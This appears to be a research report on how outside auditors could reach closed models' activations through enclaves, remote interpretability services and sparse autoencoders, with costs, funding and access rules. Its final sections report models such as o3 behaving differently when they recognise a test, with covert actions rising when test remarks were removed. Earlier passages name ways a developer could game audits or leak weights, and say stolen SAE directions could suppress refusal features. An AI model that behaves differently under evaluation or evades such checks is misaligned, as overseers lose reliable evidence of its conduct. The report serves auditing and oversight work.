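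Export controls are currently less of an obstacle. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would most likely not have applied to activations anyway, because it covered weights.

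No later US rule aimed specifically at weights or activations appears to have replaced it. Broader controls on military uses and weapons technology could still apply, for example if a foreign auditor captured activations while testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. In a government facility for classified material, the rules on classified information would determine what may leave.

For most audits, the contract with the developer probably restricts exports more than either kind of law does. Trade-secret law gives developers a reason to insist on strict terms, because a company in the US or the EU can lose protection for a secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it.

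## Running the auditor's analysis beside the model

If activations can't leave the secure environment, the auditor can send the analysis in and take out only the result. Suppose an auditor wants to run a lie-detection probe on 500 texts of 200 tokens each. The activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking come to 1.4 gigabytes, but the 500 scores fit in 2 kilobytes, and a reviewer can read them before release.

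Bringing the auditor's code into the secure environment can be harder than exporting the scores it produces. Whoever guards the model has to be confident that the code won't leak the model, and the auditor needs some evidence that the machine ran the code on the right model.

### Sending operations to a shared model

Researchers who study open-weight models can already work this way. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python library called NNsight and a hosting service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code, and NNsight turns it into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and the values each one uses. NNsight then sends the graph and the prompt to NDIF instead of running the code on the researcher's computer.

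In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one MLP layer to a high value. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment runs as follows:

1. NNsight builds the graph. It can check on the researcher's own computer that the sizes of all the values fit together, without running the model.
2. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that hold the model. If several GPUs share the model, each receives the whole graph.
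3. When the forward pass reaches the chosen layer, the software overwrites the three numbers, and the pass continues.
4. NDIF returns the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`, in this case the model's output, and discards the rest.

Reading activations for a probe works the same way, except that the graph doesn't write anything back. A graph can't use a value from a later layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the two would depend on each other, so an experiment that needs this takes several passes. In an earlier version of the paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe sessions, which keep values on the server between passes. They mention training probes as one use, so a researcher could train a probe remotely and download only the finished weights.

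Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, instead sends activations to the researcher, who changes them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with NDIF over a connection of about 60 megabytes a second. The two were about equally fast at plain text processing, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment replaced activations. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking produces 115 megabytes of activations, so Petals' approach would add about two seconds in each direction at that speed.

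Anthropic has built a similar system, Garçon, for its own researchers. It runs whatever code they write, which could interfere with other people's experiments, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only graphs made of known operations, which lets many users share one copy. This restriction could also help with audits because, before running anything, an operator could work out from the graph which values would leave and how large they would be, which is much harder with arbitrary code.

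### NDIF's models, limits and funding

By mid-2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Presumably, hot models are already loaded and users have to wait for warm ones. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind today's strongest open-weight models. Users can also ask NDIF to load other open models.

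The hardware consists of one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older, smaller A40s each. The eight H200s together have about 1.13 terabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte, so at those precisions the machine can hold either model but not both. Kimi K2 Thinking would also fit, but capturing three billion tokens from it at Goodfire's speed would occupy the whole machine for 60 hours, and nobody else could run the other large models there during that time.

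NDIF's *Get Started* offers free access keys, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the government-funded computers to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, would need a US-affiliated collaborator to use them, or it could install the software on its own machines, since the code is public.

The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to launch the service, according to the university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. HigherGov, a site that tracks US government contracts and grants, shows about $6.2 million committed by October 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start.

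NDIF doesn't host proprietary models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage commercial developers to adopt the system and consider this technically feasible, but a developer would have to change several things first. Users can save any value with `.save()`, including raw activations. NDIF also gives them a copy of the parameters to work with, which protects the shared model from changes but doesn't keep the parameters secret. To write an experiment, they download an outline of the model that omits the weights but shows the width and depth.

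The auditor also has secrets. NDIF receives the prompts and the graph, so a developer who ran such a service could see what the auditor was testing and train the next model to pass those tests.

### The 2024 enclave pilot

An enclave can hide each side's material from the other. OpenMined arranged an early test of this with GPT-2 for Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. The test used only five rows of a biology dataset as questions, and the enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, which neither Anthropic nor the institute controlled.

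*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how the two sides agreed on what to run. Each side kept its material on its own server, next to a mock version with the same format but made-up contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks and submitted it with rules about which inputs it could use, how it would run and who would receive the results. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then received the real model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

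Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent moving the files, running the code and returning the results. The earlier figure of just under two hours may count different steps. If an auditor changed the code a dozen times a day and each change took 28 minutes to approve, the approvals would take more than five hours.

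OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed its central milestone of having two organisations protect material that was actually confidential. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture. For future trials, Trask and colleagues suggested using NNsight to hide it. NNsight as used on NDIF shows the architecture, so hiding it would need an extra layer of software, perhaps a mock model with a different width and depth.

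### The 2026 double-blind evaluation

Google DeepMind took the next step with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a private model small enough to run on one H100. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives benchmark contamination as the main reason. If a model has seen the test questions during training, its score is a poor measure of its abilities, and questions sent through a developer's ordinary interface may end up in training data.

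Two evaluators took part. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The evaluators sent encrypted prompts and evaluation code, Google sent the weights and the code that runs the model, and the enclave generated the replies. Google could not see the prompts or the replies. Trask and colleagues describe a general design in which the evaluator receives only aggregate scores. But in AVERI's test, its own staff decrypted and graded the replies, so the replies themselves seem to have left the enclave.

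Unlike the organisations in the 2024 pilot, both sides might have code that they don't want to show each other. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, for instance, but not one that opens a network connection. The other side can't read the hidden code but knows that it has no direct way to send data out.

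This worked only partly for Gemini. Google's code uses proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering for the trial. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or have the software check it against the list. Google told AVERI about this limitation in advance, and AVERI accepted it.

AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. Google owned the model and provided the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build needs private signing keys. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would probably want another company's cloud, as in the 2024 pilot, and an independent attestation service.

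The evaluation tested prompts and outputs, not the model's internals. Trask and colleagues list activation probing and steering among the evaluations that require the weights, but they tried neither. Pour Demain's test with vLLM-Lens shows that an enclave can run such tools on an open model. Nobody appears to have reported running them in an enclave with a private model and an outside auditor.

Adding activations would also weaken the protection that the approved list gives the developer. The list stops hidden code from opening a connection, but a few lines of permitted arithmetic could still copy weights into the agreed result, for example in a column labelled "probe score". The developer would therefore also need to limit the result's size and format.

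Trask and colleagues consider human coordination the main bottleneck. They hope standard software will eventually ease it by reducing the checks to something like the padlock icon in a web browser. Interpretability code changes more often than benchmark code, but developers could approve a fixed set of operations once, such as "apply a linear probe at this layer and return one score per text", and let auditors reuse them with different texts.

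### Training an SAE inside

Training an SAE takes more compute than any of these trials used, but the auditor can do it without exporting activations. The auditor sends in the training code and either supplies text or chooses a public dataset the operator already has. The environment captures the activations, trains the SAE and finds the passages that activate each feature most strongly, so the auditor can label the features.

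The SAE from the earlier example, with 57,344 features for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, takes up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Goodfire's 33 terabytes of training data is about 20,000 times larger. The table compares the finished SAE with larger tools for the same model. The last column assumes the previous section's cap of about 19 kilobytes a second, at which exporting the model's weights would take a year.

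| Finished tool | Size | Compared with the model's weights | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for one layer, 57,344 features | 1.6 GB | 0.3% | 1 day |
| SAE for one layer, a million features | 29 GB | 5% | 18 days |
| 61 SAEs, one per layer, 57,344 features each | 100 GB | 17% | 2 months |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1.6 TB | 270% | 2.7 years |

A single SAE of ordinary size could therefore be exported even from a tightly restricted environment. A full set of SAEs would be difficult to export, and a cross-layer transcoder would be larger than the model it describes.

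A developer might still object to exporting the single SAE, because it reveals information about the model. Each feature's direction is a list of 7,168 numbers, which is the model's width. The labels show which concepts the model distinguishes at that layer and how finely, which could hint at its training data. Someone who had also stolen the weights could use the directions to steer the model, for example by suppressing features connected with refusing dangerous requests. Without the weights, the SAE is much less useful to a thief, since it can't generate text and needs the model's activations as input. A transcoder is probably more sensitive, because it approximates part of the model's computation.

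The auditor may not need to export the SAE. Lists of active features and the passages that activate them are often enough for a report, and they take up little space. But if the SAE stays on the developer's computers, the developer can study it and perhaps train the next model so that the incriminating features stay inactive. An auditor who plans to return would do better to keep the SAE with an independent operator.

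Capturing and training take about 490 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed, or somewhat more in an enclave. A mistake can waste many of those hours, and it is harder to diagnose when the auditor can't copy a sample of the data to a laptop. The auditor can reduce this risk by rehearsing on an open-weight model of similar size, then moving the tested code to the private one. During the real run, the environment could send out a few numbers every minute, such as the reconstruction error and the average number of active features. These would show whether training is working without revealing any individual activation.

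### Borrowing the developer's SAE

A developer that already trains SAEs for its own research could lend one to the auditor. The auditor would send in texts and get back the features active on each token. This would save nearly all of the 490 GPU-hours, as well as the storage. However, the auditor would be relying on a tool made by the company it was auditing.

The SAE might be misleading even if the developer is honest. An SAE trained on ordinary web text could miss the problem the auditor is looking for, as happened with the instilled bias in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example. A dishonest developer could also delete features, give others harmless labels, or lend an SAE for a layer where the problem hardly shows.

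An auditor can test some of this with a small capture inside the environment. A suitable measure is the unexplained share, which is one minus the explained variance:

unexplained share = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over all the tokens in the test. At Goodfire's speed, one eight-GPU machine would take about 12 minutes to capture the activations for ten million tokens. If the result is much worse than the developer's figure on similar text, the SAE may belong to another version of the model.

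This average can't reveal a missing rare feature. Suppose a concept occurs once in ten million tokens, its feature accounts for half the variation on those tokens, and the amount of variation is similar across all tokens. Deleting the feature would raise the unexplained share by only 0.000005 percentage points. If the auditor instead chose texts in which every tenth token involved the concept, the share would rise by five percentage points. The test should therefore include plenty of text about whatever the auditor suspects.

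Linear probes offer another check on the SAE. The auditor collects a few hundred examples labelled for a property, such as whether a reply is honest, and trains one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. If only the first probe works on new examples, the SAE has probably lost the information. The auditor could also train a probe on the difference, x − x̂, to see whether the property is in the part the SAE leaves out. These checks need only megabytes of activations, but they work only for properties the auditor has thought of.

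To look for unexpected gaps, the auditor could train a small SAE and compare its features with the borrowed ones. If Koriagin and colleagues' results carry over to larger models, capturing the training data would take about 13 GPU-hours with a stored set of 80 million activations. Software would match each feature in the new SAE to the borrowed feature with the most similar direction. Training starts from random numbers, so even two SAEs trained in good faith won't match completely. The auditor would have to examine each unmatched feature before drawing conclusions.

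The labels are easier to check. The auditor can read the passages that activate a feature before looking at the developer's label, or steer the model with the feature and see whether its behaviour changes as expected from the label. The auditor should also check some features that the developer considers unimportant, since a deliberately false label is most useful on a feature that nobody examines.

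All these checks assume that the activations come from the model under audit. If the developer's server produces both the activations and the SAE's results, it could return convincing fakes. Attestation can show that the agreed model and software are running. The developer could also give the auditor a hash of the SAE file before seeing the test texts, so that the auditor could detect any later change to the SAE.

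### Reusing an SAE on a new version

An auditor may be able to reuse a trained SAE after the developer updates the model. The evidence so far comes mostly from chat versions of open models, which developers make by training a base model further on conversations. Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B with several they trained on its chat version, and found further support for earlier results that SAEs trained on a base model can also faithfully reconstruct its chat version's activations. McDougall and colleagues later used base SAEs as the starting point for training chat SAEs, which also suggests that many features carry over.

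An old SAE can have good reconstruction on average and still miss something new. If an update gave the model a hidden objective, an SAE trained before the update might have no feature for it. Reuse therefore seems safest for tracking problems the auditor has already found, and riskiest for discovering what the update changed.

An auditor could start by running the same texts through both versions of the model and comparing the SAE's unexplained share. Texts where the share rises sharply would be good places to look for changes, and the auditor could continue training the SAE on new activations from them. The auditor would also need to recheck the feature labels, because a feature might respond to different passages after the update.

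If the developer trained the new model from scratch, the old SAE is unlikely to be useful. The two models may have different widths, in which case the SAE can't take the new activations as input. Even if the widths match, each model will have learned its own arrangement of directions.

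## Who hosts the work and who pays

Training an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking costs a few thousand dollars in rented hardware. Storing all the data behind Gemma Scope 2 on rented disks would cost about two million dollars a month. If a developer tells an auditor that interpretability is too expensive to host, that could be true of Gemma Scope 2 but not of the single-layer SAE.

### Renting GPUs and disks

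The hardware bill has two parts:

cost = GPU-hours × price per hour + terabytes × price per month × months

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median hourly prices for November 2026, without any commitment, of $4.61 for an H200 and $3.92 for an H100. Goodfire doesn't name the GPUs it used, but H200s are a reasonable assumption because a model this size barely fits on eight H100s. The 480 GPU-hours of its capture would then cost about $2,200.

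The same hours would cost $1,000 at Beam, the cheapest provider in the index, and $6,600 at Microsoft Azure, the most expensive. An auditor can't choose on price alone, because the developer has to trust the provider with its weights. None of these prices is specifically for confidential computing, which would also add 10 to 20% to the hours.

These calculations assume that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, close to what large cloud providers have charged for standard storage for years. Goodfire's 33 terabytes would cost $660 a month. The table applies the same prices to larger projects, and the hours for the last two come from the earlier formulas.

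| Work | GPU-hours | GPU cost | Data stored | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day of probing and steering on eight GPUs | 64 | $300 | a few MB | under $1 |
| One-layer SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking | 490 | $2,300 | 33 TB | $660 |
| Full SAE suite for Kimi K2 Thinking | at least 7,600 | $35,000 | 7.9 PB | $158,000 |
| A suite like Gemma Scope 2 | at least 28,000 | $129,000 | 110 PB | $2.2 million |

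Real training runs have taken up to seven times as long as the formulas predict. Even at seven times the predicted length, the GPUs for a suite like Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $900,000, less than storing the 110 petabytes of data for two weeks. Google DeepMind (2025) doesn't state how long the team kept the data or whether it held everything at once. If the team deleted each model's activations before capturing the next model's, the monthly storage bill would be much lower.

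Buying disks is cheaper than renting them long-term. The 5,500 drives needed for 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million at an assumed $400 each, the same as one month's rent. Servers, spare drives and electricity would add to the purchase cost.

A team may also be able to avoid most of the storage by training the SAEs in ten groups and running the models again for each group, feeding the activations straight into the SAEs as in *Llama Scope*. Running all five Gemma 3 models once over 10 billion tokens takes about 500 GPU-hours by the formula, or $2,300. Even at a fifth of that speed, the team could repeat the capture nearly 200 times for the price of one month's storage. Each group would need about 1.6 terabytes of GPU memory during training, or twelve H200s, plus space for the model. These figures are only calculations, and the software would be harder to write than a pipeline that reads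 from disk.

For Goodfire's capture at rental prices, ten days of storage cost $220, a tenth of the cost of a new capture. After 100 days, storage has cost as much as a new capture. An auditor who rents disks should therefore train the SAEs soon after the capture and then delete the data. Lieberum and colleagues found storage much cheaper than generating activations again, but they were probably counting the cost of Google's own disks. The comparison also changes if one run of the model supplies activations to many SAEs at once.

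### Rising prices and scarce GPUs

Any price here may soon be out of date. Early in 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, raised the price of a machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. By August, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the same machine at $47.76, 38% above the $34.61 rate. At the August price, the capture costs $2,900.

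Newer chips cost more per hour. Sarı puts the median price at $7.99 for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. These chips also do more work per hour, so an audit on them wouldn't necessarily cost twice as much.

Finding a machine can be harder than paying for it. Sarı could confirm that GPUs were available for only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings, although many providers don't publish their stock. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also described clusters as hard to rent.

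AWS's capacity blocks deal with the shortage by letting customers book machines up to eight weeks ahead. Customers pay in advance for at least a day, so an auditor who booked ten machines for Goodfire's six-hour job would pay for 24 hours, or about $11,500. One machine could do the job in 60 hours, and booking it for three days would cost $3,400.

Spot rental also saves money. It costs about 46% less for GPUs of this generation because the provider can take the machines back at any moment. Capture suits spot rental fairly well, because each document is independent and the job can resume where it stopped. In an enclave, though, every interruption would mean repeating the attestation check and the transfer of 594 gigabytes of weights.

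### What the rental price leaves out

The GPU sits idle for part of the day, with the model loaded, while researchers look at a result and change the code before trying again. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations that last from less than a week to more than 20 business days. The table shows the estimated cost of a four-week audit in which researchers train one SAE. The estimate uses a rate of $100 an hour per person including overheads, which is probably low for this kind of work. It also assumes that the developer's reviewer checks a dozen code changes a day and spends 28 minutes on each, the time that approval took in the 2024 pilot.

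| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s for 28 days | 5,376 GPU-hours × $4.61 | $24,800 |
| Storage for one month | 33 TB × $20 | $700 |
| Two engineers for the auditor | 320 hours × $100 | $32,000 |
| One reviewer for the developer | 112 hours × $100 | $11,200 |
| **Total** | | **$68,700** |

Capture and training use only 9% of the GPU-hours in this budget. Most of the money goes to people and idle machine time. Faster capture software would save little, but having the developer approve a set of operations once would cut the reviewer's hours and the idle time. Returning the machine between experiments would also save money, if the auditor could be sure of getting another one.

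The budget leaves out the cost of setting up the secure environment. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards take time and experience, and that a developer's staff may lack one or both. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and following common standards so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. Hurel and colleagues assign each security measure in their framework to the developer, the evaluator or both, which would at least show who has to budget for it.

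Developers also need their GPUs for other work, especially just before a launch, though the amount of computing is small for them. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, Goodfire's capture would take the equivalent of 17 seconds of the whole fleet, or about three minutes for a model with ten times as many active parameters. Timing is more of a problem. The developer has to keep a fixed version of the model running while its engineers may still be changing the model, and some of those engineers would have to help the auditor. Charnock and colleagues warn that longer evaluations could interfere with release schedules.

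A developer could truthfully say that an audit is disruptive, but GPU prices are a weak reason to refuse a request for a single sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the developer's objection really is the price of GPUs, the auditor could offer to pay for them.

### Who could pay

Whoever pays for the hardware often controls when the work happens and when it stops. But a philanthropic grant may pay for GPUs that a cloud company runs, for research on model weights that the developer can withhold.

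| Payer | Who schedules the work | Who can stop it | Effect on the auditor's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own GPUs | Developer | Developer | Weak, because the developer can delay or end an awkward analysis |
| Auditor, on rented GPUs | Auditor, once the developer agrees to take part | Auditor, the cloud company, or the developer by withholding approval | Stronger, if the auditor can afford it |
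| Government institute, on a public computer | The institute and the computer's operator | The institute or the operator | Independent of the developer, but exposed to political pressure |
| Philanthropic funder | Whoever hosts the work | The host, while the funder can decline to renew the grant | Depends on the host and on the funder's other interests |
| Publicly funded facility | Facility | Facility | Strong, if the developer will send its model there |

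**The developer** can host the work most cheaply because it already has the GPUs, the weights and the engineers, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, as happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. They also cite Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

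Paying for GPUs probably creates less of a conflict than paying the auditor's salaries, because the auditor doesn't keep the money. But it still gives the developer some influence, since the developer can refuse if the auditor has to ask for more GPU time whenever something looks suspicious. A better arrangement would fix the GPU hours before the audit starts and let the auditor decide how to use them. The developer could also pay the cloud provider in advance for an account that only the auditor can close.

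**The auditor** could pay directly. In the double-blind evaluations that Trask and colleagues describe, the party that launches and pays for the enclave has one special power, the ability to shut it down. A shutdown can do more harm to interpretability work than to a benchmark, which can be restarted, because a shutdown two days into a capture could destroy most of an SAE's training data. An auditor who launches the enclave removes the risk that the developer will shut it down. The developer can still veto code, which runs only when both parties have approved it.

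A small organisation could afford one audit at $68,700, but not many. Twelve a year would cost over $800,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has 21 to 50 employees, and that Apollo Research has 15 to 20. They report that outside assessors generally work with a fraction of the developers' computing budgets.

**A government institute** can have far more money. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year, with over 100 technical staff. The institute can also use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that cost about £225 million and has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips. Each GH200 combines a GPU similar to an H100 with a CPU. If the GPUs were as fast as Goodfire's, the capture would take the whole machine just over five minutes.

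The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which the institute doesn't own, and researchers all over the country use it. When the government announced the project in 2023, it promised the institute priority access, which should help with scheduling but doesn't give the institute control over the machine. A developer might hesitate to put private weights on a computer with so many users. Isambard-AI therefore seems most useful for developing methods on open-weight models, as was done for vLLM-Lens, and for rehearsing an audit before running it somewhere more secure.

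A publicly funded institute does not rely on developers for money, but it still needs their permission to examine a private model. If it published a damaging report, it might find the next model harder to get, unless the law required the developer to provide it. The government could also change the institute's priorities or cut its budget.

**Philanthropic funders** have paid for much of the software. OpenMined thanks Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, for several years of support that took its secure evaluation tools from early prototypes to the trial with Google DeepMind. Grants can pay for tools that many auditors share, and for years of work before there are customers. The funder usually has no say over an individual audit. But an auditor that depends on one or two grants could close when they end, and its SAEs and records might disappear with it.

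OpenMined's early funders also included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter. Their funding doesn't show that they influenced the software, much of which outsiders can inspect. An auditor with similar funding should still disclose it. Brundage and colleagues want such disclosure to be mandatory.

**A publicly funded facility** could host audits for many organisations. Sharing would greatly reduce the idle time in the four-week budget, since one auditor could use the expensive GPUs while another read results. NDIF's users already share open-weight models in this way, but nothing similar seems to exist for private ones. The facility would decide whose work came first, so it would need rules to stop a developer or a government from delaying an unwelcome audit.

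Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and payments from businesses that use AI in risky settings. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. A levy could be very small. For example, a 0.01% levy on developers' combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $5 million a year, enough for about 70 audits like the one above. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence so far on how well the alternatives work.

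For a single SAE, the best of these options is probably an enclave that the auditor launches with money from a levy or a public fund. The developer would then be unable to control the budget or shut the enclave down. It would still have to supply the model and approve the code, whoever pays.

### Rules on access and compute

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface customers use to send prompts to a model. "Further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include activations, although a developer could dispute what is appropriate. The detailed arrangements for evaluations are left to later implementing acts, which would be a natural place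 to settle who provides the GPUs.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to evaluations that developers arrange. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. By January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not, so a European auditor could not rely on the Code to examine a private model from Moonshot AI, for instance.

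Charnock and colleagues report that the Code requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, as well as adequate resources. The Code's appendix on model evaluations includes compute budgets among these resources. This suggests that the developer pays for GPU time, or at least makes sure it is available, but it doesn't establish how much is adequate. One company could consider a few GPU-hours for a probe adequate, while an auditor might want 500 for an SAE.

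The Code is also vague about the depth of access. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but this is their own interpretation. If regulators adopted it, a developer could provide only black-box access and still claim to follow best practice. The auditor could not capture activations, however large the compute budget.

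The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and RAND, has written its own standard, AEF-1. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This ties access to the question under investigation, so an auditor looking for a hidden objective could argue that access to activations is necessary. But Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when each kind of access is needed.

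California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to commission an audit, so it gives outside auditors no right to GPU time. The law also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the state provides funding. The cluster could in principle host audits, but only if developers agreed to send their models there.

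## What access outside evaluators get and which methods they use

Neither the EU's Code nor California's law specifies how deep an outside evaluator's access must be, so each evaluator negotiates it with the developer. The contracts are usually confidential. Public information comes from system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), evaluators' own reports and a few reviews of both.

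As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have studied a closed model's activations. Charnock and colleagues write that nobody had piloted white-box access on such models. Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, list the deepest access they knew of: testing through an API, some unpublished documents, the chain of thought, model versions without safety training, one staff interview, and the company's private assurances about specific claims. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent, and both could have missed a confidential arrangement.

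The table lists cases from 2025 that these papers describe, plus one from Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). "Not disclosed" means these accounts don't include the information.

| Evaluator and subject | Access | Time | Activations | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Before release | A week or less | None known | Apollo tested for deception; the institute's methods not disclosed |
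| Outside evaluators: Claude Sonnet 4 | Before release | One week | None known | Not disclosed |
| UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI: safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Several versions of the safety filters, their scores and some design details | Not disclosed | None known | Searching for weaknesses in the safeguards |
| METR: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max | Private statements about OpenAI's expectations for future models | Not disclosed | None known | Risk analysis that extrapolated future capabilities |
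| METR: Anthropic's report on sabotage risks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None known | Review of the company's own risk assessment |
| Apollo Research with OpenAI: o3 | Editing the model's written reasoning | Not disclosed | None known | Adding and removing remarks about being in a test |

Evaluators could not use even the whole week. Brundage and colleagues describe very low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who change the model during the evaluation. Evaluators sometimes have to take a company's word in place of access. For example, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not check this itself.

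### What each access level permits

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The levels combine access to the model with information about it and time to study it.

At AL1, the lowest access level, evaluators have at least 20 business days to work with the model. They can query it, read its chain of thought, compare versions saved during training, use a version without safety training, and switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. This is enough to find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon when its safeguards are removed. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of that time, so their access fell short of AL1.

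AL2 also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data, control how it picks its next token, and see the probabilities behind each choice. Fine-tuning can bring out concealed abilities. With the probabilities, evaluators need far fewer samples. If a model would choose a dangerous option once in 200 attempts, an evaluator needs many hundreds of replies to estimate that rate from replies alone, but may be able to read it directly from the probabilities.

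AL2 doesn't include activations, although the paper's definition of grey-box access allows a limited view of them. Without activations, an evaluator at this level could not fit a 14-kilobyte linear probe, even though they could retrain the developer's model on thousands of documents.

Evaluators get activations and gradients only at AL3, which also gives them more than 20 business days and lets them train the model towards any goal they can write as a formula. This makes probes, steering, activation oracles and SAEs possible in principle. But none of the three levels specifies any compute, so a developer could grant full AL3 access on a machine too small to train an SAE.

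Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. They describe AL3 as experimental and suggest it for models whose capabilities have risen sharply or whose release depends on the evaluation. They based the levels on public information, so some evaluators may have had deeper access than they assumed.

### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testing works well for measuring what a model can do, but less well for determining whether it behaves well only because it detects signs that it is being tested. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued in a post that this problem, known as evaluation awareness, makes white-box access necessary. AVERI, the auditing non-profit that took part in the Gemini trial, collaborated on the post.

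According to their system cards, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all wrote in their chain of thought that they suspected they were being tested. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought can count such remarks, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness in its model Mythos Preview, using probes derived from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5% and written awareness at a rate of 0.8%. If the two groups don't overlap, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed about eight cases in nine. Anthropic later used natural language autoencoders and found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. All these figures depend on how reliable the tools are, and the 16% may come from different tests.

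A model's awareness of being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on o3 by editing its reasoning. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised could therefore have understated its rate of covert actions by almost half.

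This is good evidence that evaluation awareness distorts results, but the researchers only had to edit text. The case for giving evaluators access to activations depends more on Anthropic's steering experiments. Anthropic suppressed the internal directions linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research gives no figure for the increase. Steering can disturb a model in unrelated ways, so an auditor would want to repeat the experiment with a random direction of the same strength.

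Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. The Code of Practice already mentions activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, for a developer's in-house evaluators. Apollo Research's request implies that outsiders could not steer Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview as Anthropic's own staff did.

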